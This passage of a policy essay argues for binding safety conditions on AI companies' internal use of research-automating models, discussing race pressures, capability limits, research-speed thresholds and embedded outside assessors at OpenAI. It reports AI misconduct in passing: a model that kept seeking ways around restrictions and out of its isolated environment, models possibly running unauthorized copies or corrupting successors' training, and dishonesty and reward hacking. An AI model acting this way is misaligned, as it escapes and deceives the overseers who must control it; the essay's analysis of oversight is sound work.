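A bigger problem is that none of these methods can establish whether a company follows its own framework. Stelling and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and the institute had to assume that official company reports were true. A company may do less than its framework requires, or more. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 before its framework required it to, but that would not have changed the framework's score.

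### The case for binding internal use

The argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Stix and colleagues wrote for Apollo Research, can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

**A research model acts inside the company first.** This premise is hard to dispute. A condition on release therefore covers little of the danger from a model that automates AI research, though it covers most of the danger from one that helps people make weapons. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or try to corrupt its successor's training. It also points out that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model just before release could not have caught it.

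Customers, researchers and journalists find many faults in released models that the company's own staff missed, but they cannot examine a model that is only used internally. This argument for binding rules on internal use was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, because California receives confidential summaries of internal-use risk and some companies have let in outside assessors. The public still has no reliable way to learn that a powerful internal model exists.

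**Each gain speeds the next.** Suppose the first generation of a model takes 20 weeks to develop and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The ninth would take just over three weeks, and six generations, starting with the ninth, would fit between two quarterly reports to a regulator. This premise is the least certain, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power, so the gains might shrink instead of compounding. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic is consistent with either outcome.

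If all three premises hold, a developer could pass through the most dangerous period of AI research without a release condition ever applying, so a framework should set conditions on internal use as well as on training and release. But the premises don't show that a company should ban internal use altogether, and the objections are much stronger against a ban than against conditions.

### Losing ground to less careful rivals

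If one company pauses alone, a less cautious competitor may take the lead. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that applying strong safeguards regardless of competitors could be counterproductive. The objection matters more for internal use than for release. A company loses sales when it delays a release, but if it also stops using its best model for research, it falls behind on the next model.

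Conditions on internal use are often much less burdensome than a halt, however. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring takes about a sixth of the computing power that the models and their monitors use in total, which is a large share but unlikely to decide a race. OpenAI also slowed down while its main rival did not, and still released Astra within weeks. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since the pause was short and partial.

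For a long halt, a company would need its competitors to stop too. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted that this would depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

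OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is more specific. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This answers the objection in principle, because a company that stopped at a shared limit would know that its rivals had to stop there too. If the limits applied to models as soon as they were trained, they would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

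A model's capability is hard to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that no company could go below without showing its safeguards.

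Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

That last criticism is especially serious for automated research, because reinforcement learning turns a good predictor of text into an agent that can complete long tasks. A company at the perplexity limit could keep the same underlying model, train it much more heavily to do research, give it better tools and run ten times as many copies. The limit would not capture any of these changes. A shared limit on internal research would need at least one measure of models' ability to do work, such as how long a task they can finish alone.

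### Finding risks by using the model

Companies discover some dangers only when their own staff start using a model. For example, OpenAI temporarily withdrew a long-running model from its staff. IT Brief New Zealand reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, while this one kept looking for ways around it, including ways out of its isolated environment. If OpenAI had kept the model from all its staff until it passed every test, the company might have released it without knowing about this behaviour.

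A rule can allow for this by treating small trials differently from ordinary use, based on the institute's distinction between development access and broad deployment. A few teams could study the model under close monitoring, but the rest of the company would get it only after outside tests were finished. Under such a rule, OpenAI would still have learned the same lesson from its limited rollout.

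The objection is harder to answer when failures are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Ten testers who each give it 20 tasks a day for ten days would have about an 18% chance of seeing it happen. A thousand engineers working at the same rate would have an 86% chance of seeing it on the first day, but they would probably be using the model on the company's real code at the time.

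No trial of reasonable size will find every such failure, which is a good reason to widen access in steps, with monitoring that can catch a failure and a way to stop the model quickly. It is a much weaker reason to go straight from a small team to the whole company, or to have thousands of copies work on the next model before anyone outside the company has examined this one.

### Measuring the speed of research

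The last objection is that nobody knows how to write a good threshold for AI research. SaferAI's results support it. A company that copied the best of its peers could score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that other industries offer models for good governance, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

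A rule that required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of progress would be hard to apply in practice. METR's work at Anthropic put the speedup at 1.1 to 2.9 times, a range that falls on both sides of that threshold, so a company could choose the figure it preferred.

One remedy is to require in advance that a company act whenever it cannot rule out that it has crossed the line. Under that rule, an upper estimate of 2.9 would be enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The rule would cause some false alarms, which are tolerable if the response is closer monitoring but much less so if it is a long halt.

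Another is to tie some rules to things a company can count. It knows how many copies of a model it is running, whether they can change training code, and how many of their changes go in without human review. A rule could require an outside test before a model gets permission to edit the code that trains its successor, regardless of how much the model speeds up research. Such rules are crude, because ten excellent copies may matter more than a thousand poor ones, but a company would find it hard to dispute whether a rule applied.

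Measurement of the pace itself may also be improving. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. METR used it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI systems doing research, and it has the gaps that Kaplan described. Still, the change is large, and a company can report this measure continuously.

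### What would count as verification

Suppose a developer promised to run no more than 100 copies of a research model until outside tests were complete. An assessor who wanted to check this would need several things:

- a list of every model running inside the company, compared with records of computing use, so that a model missing from the list would show up as unexplained activity on the chips;
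- logs of what the copies had done and which systems they could reach;
- private conversations with the engineers who used them;
- the right to tell the public, or at least a regulator, that the company had broken its promise.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better precedent for assessing internal use than testing a model before release. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, but they approved which private information METR could publish. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whatever the companies were releasing.

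Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the heads of leading AI companies called for them in September 2026 as the first step in pacing development. Apollo Research proposed that a developer state its safety claims and that the assessors try to prove them true or false. It warned that the assessors' work might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not affect the company's decisions.

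On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The details come from the organisations' announcements and from OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six staff for four months; two public reports, one of them covering internal deployment |
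| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, without payment; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

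Apollo Research's work comes closest to verifying internal use. One of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models subvert controls during internal deployment. Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an audit, and Mowshowitz compared it to contract work.

The limits on publication matter most for models that outsiders can't use. Transluce's staff will see at least one such internal-only model but may not publish results about any of them, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including any serious problems that Transluce can't make public.

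Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that thieves could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company has broken its own rules.

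Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

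Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. Both judgments seem fair. The assessors can test some of OpenAI's claims against internal evidence, which readers of its framework cannot do. But none of the published terms requires a full list of the models in use, so assessors could examine everything OpenAI showed them and still miss a model.

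OpenAI's first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four organisations' stated tasks includes measuring how much the company's models speed up its research. Unless someone studies OpenAI as METR studied Anthropic, assessors might correctly report that thousands of copies of a model had followed every instruction, and the public would still not know how much sooner the next model would arrive.
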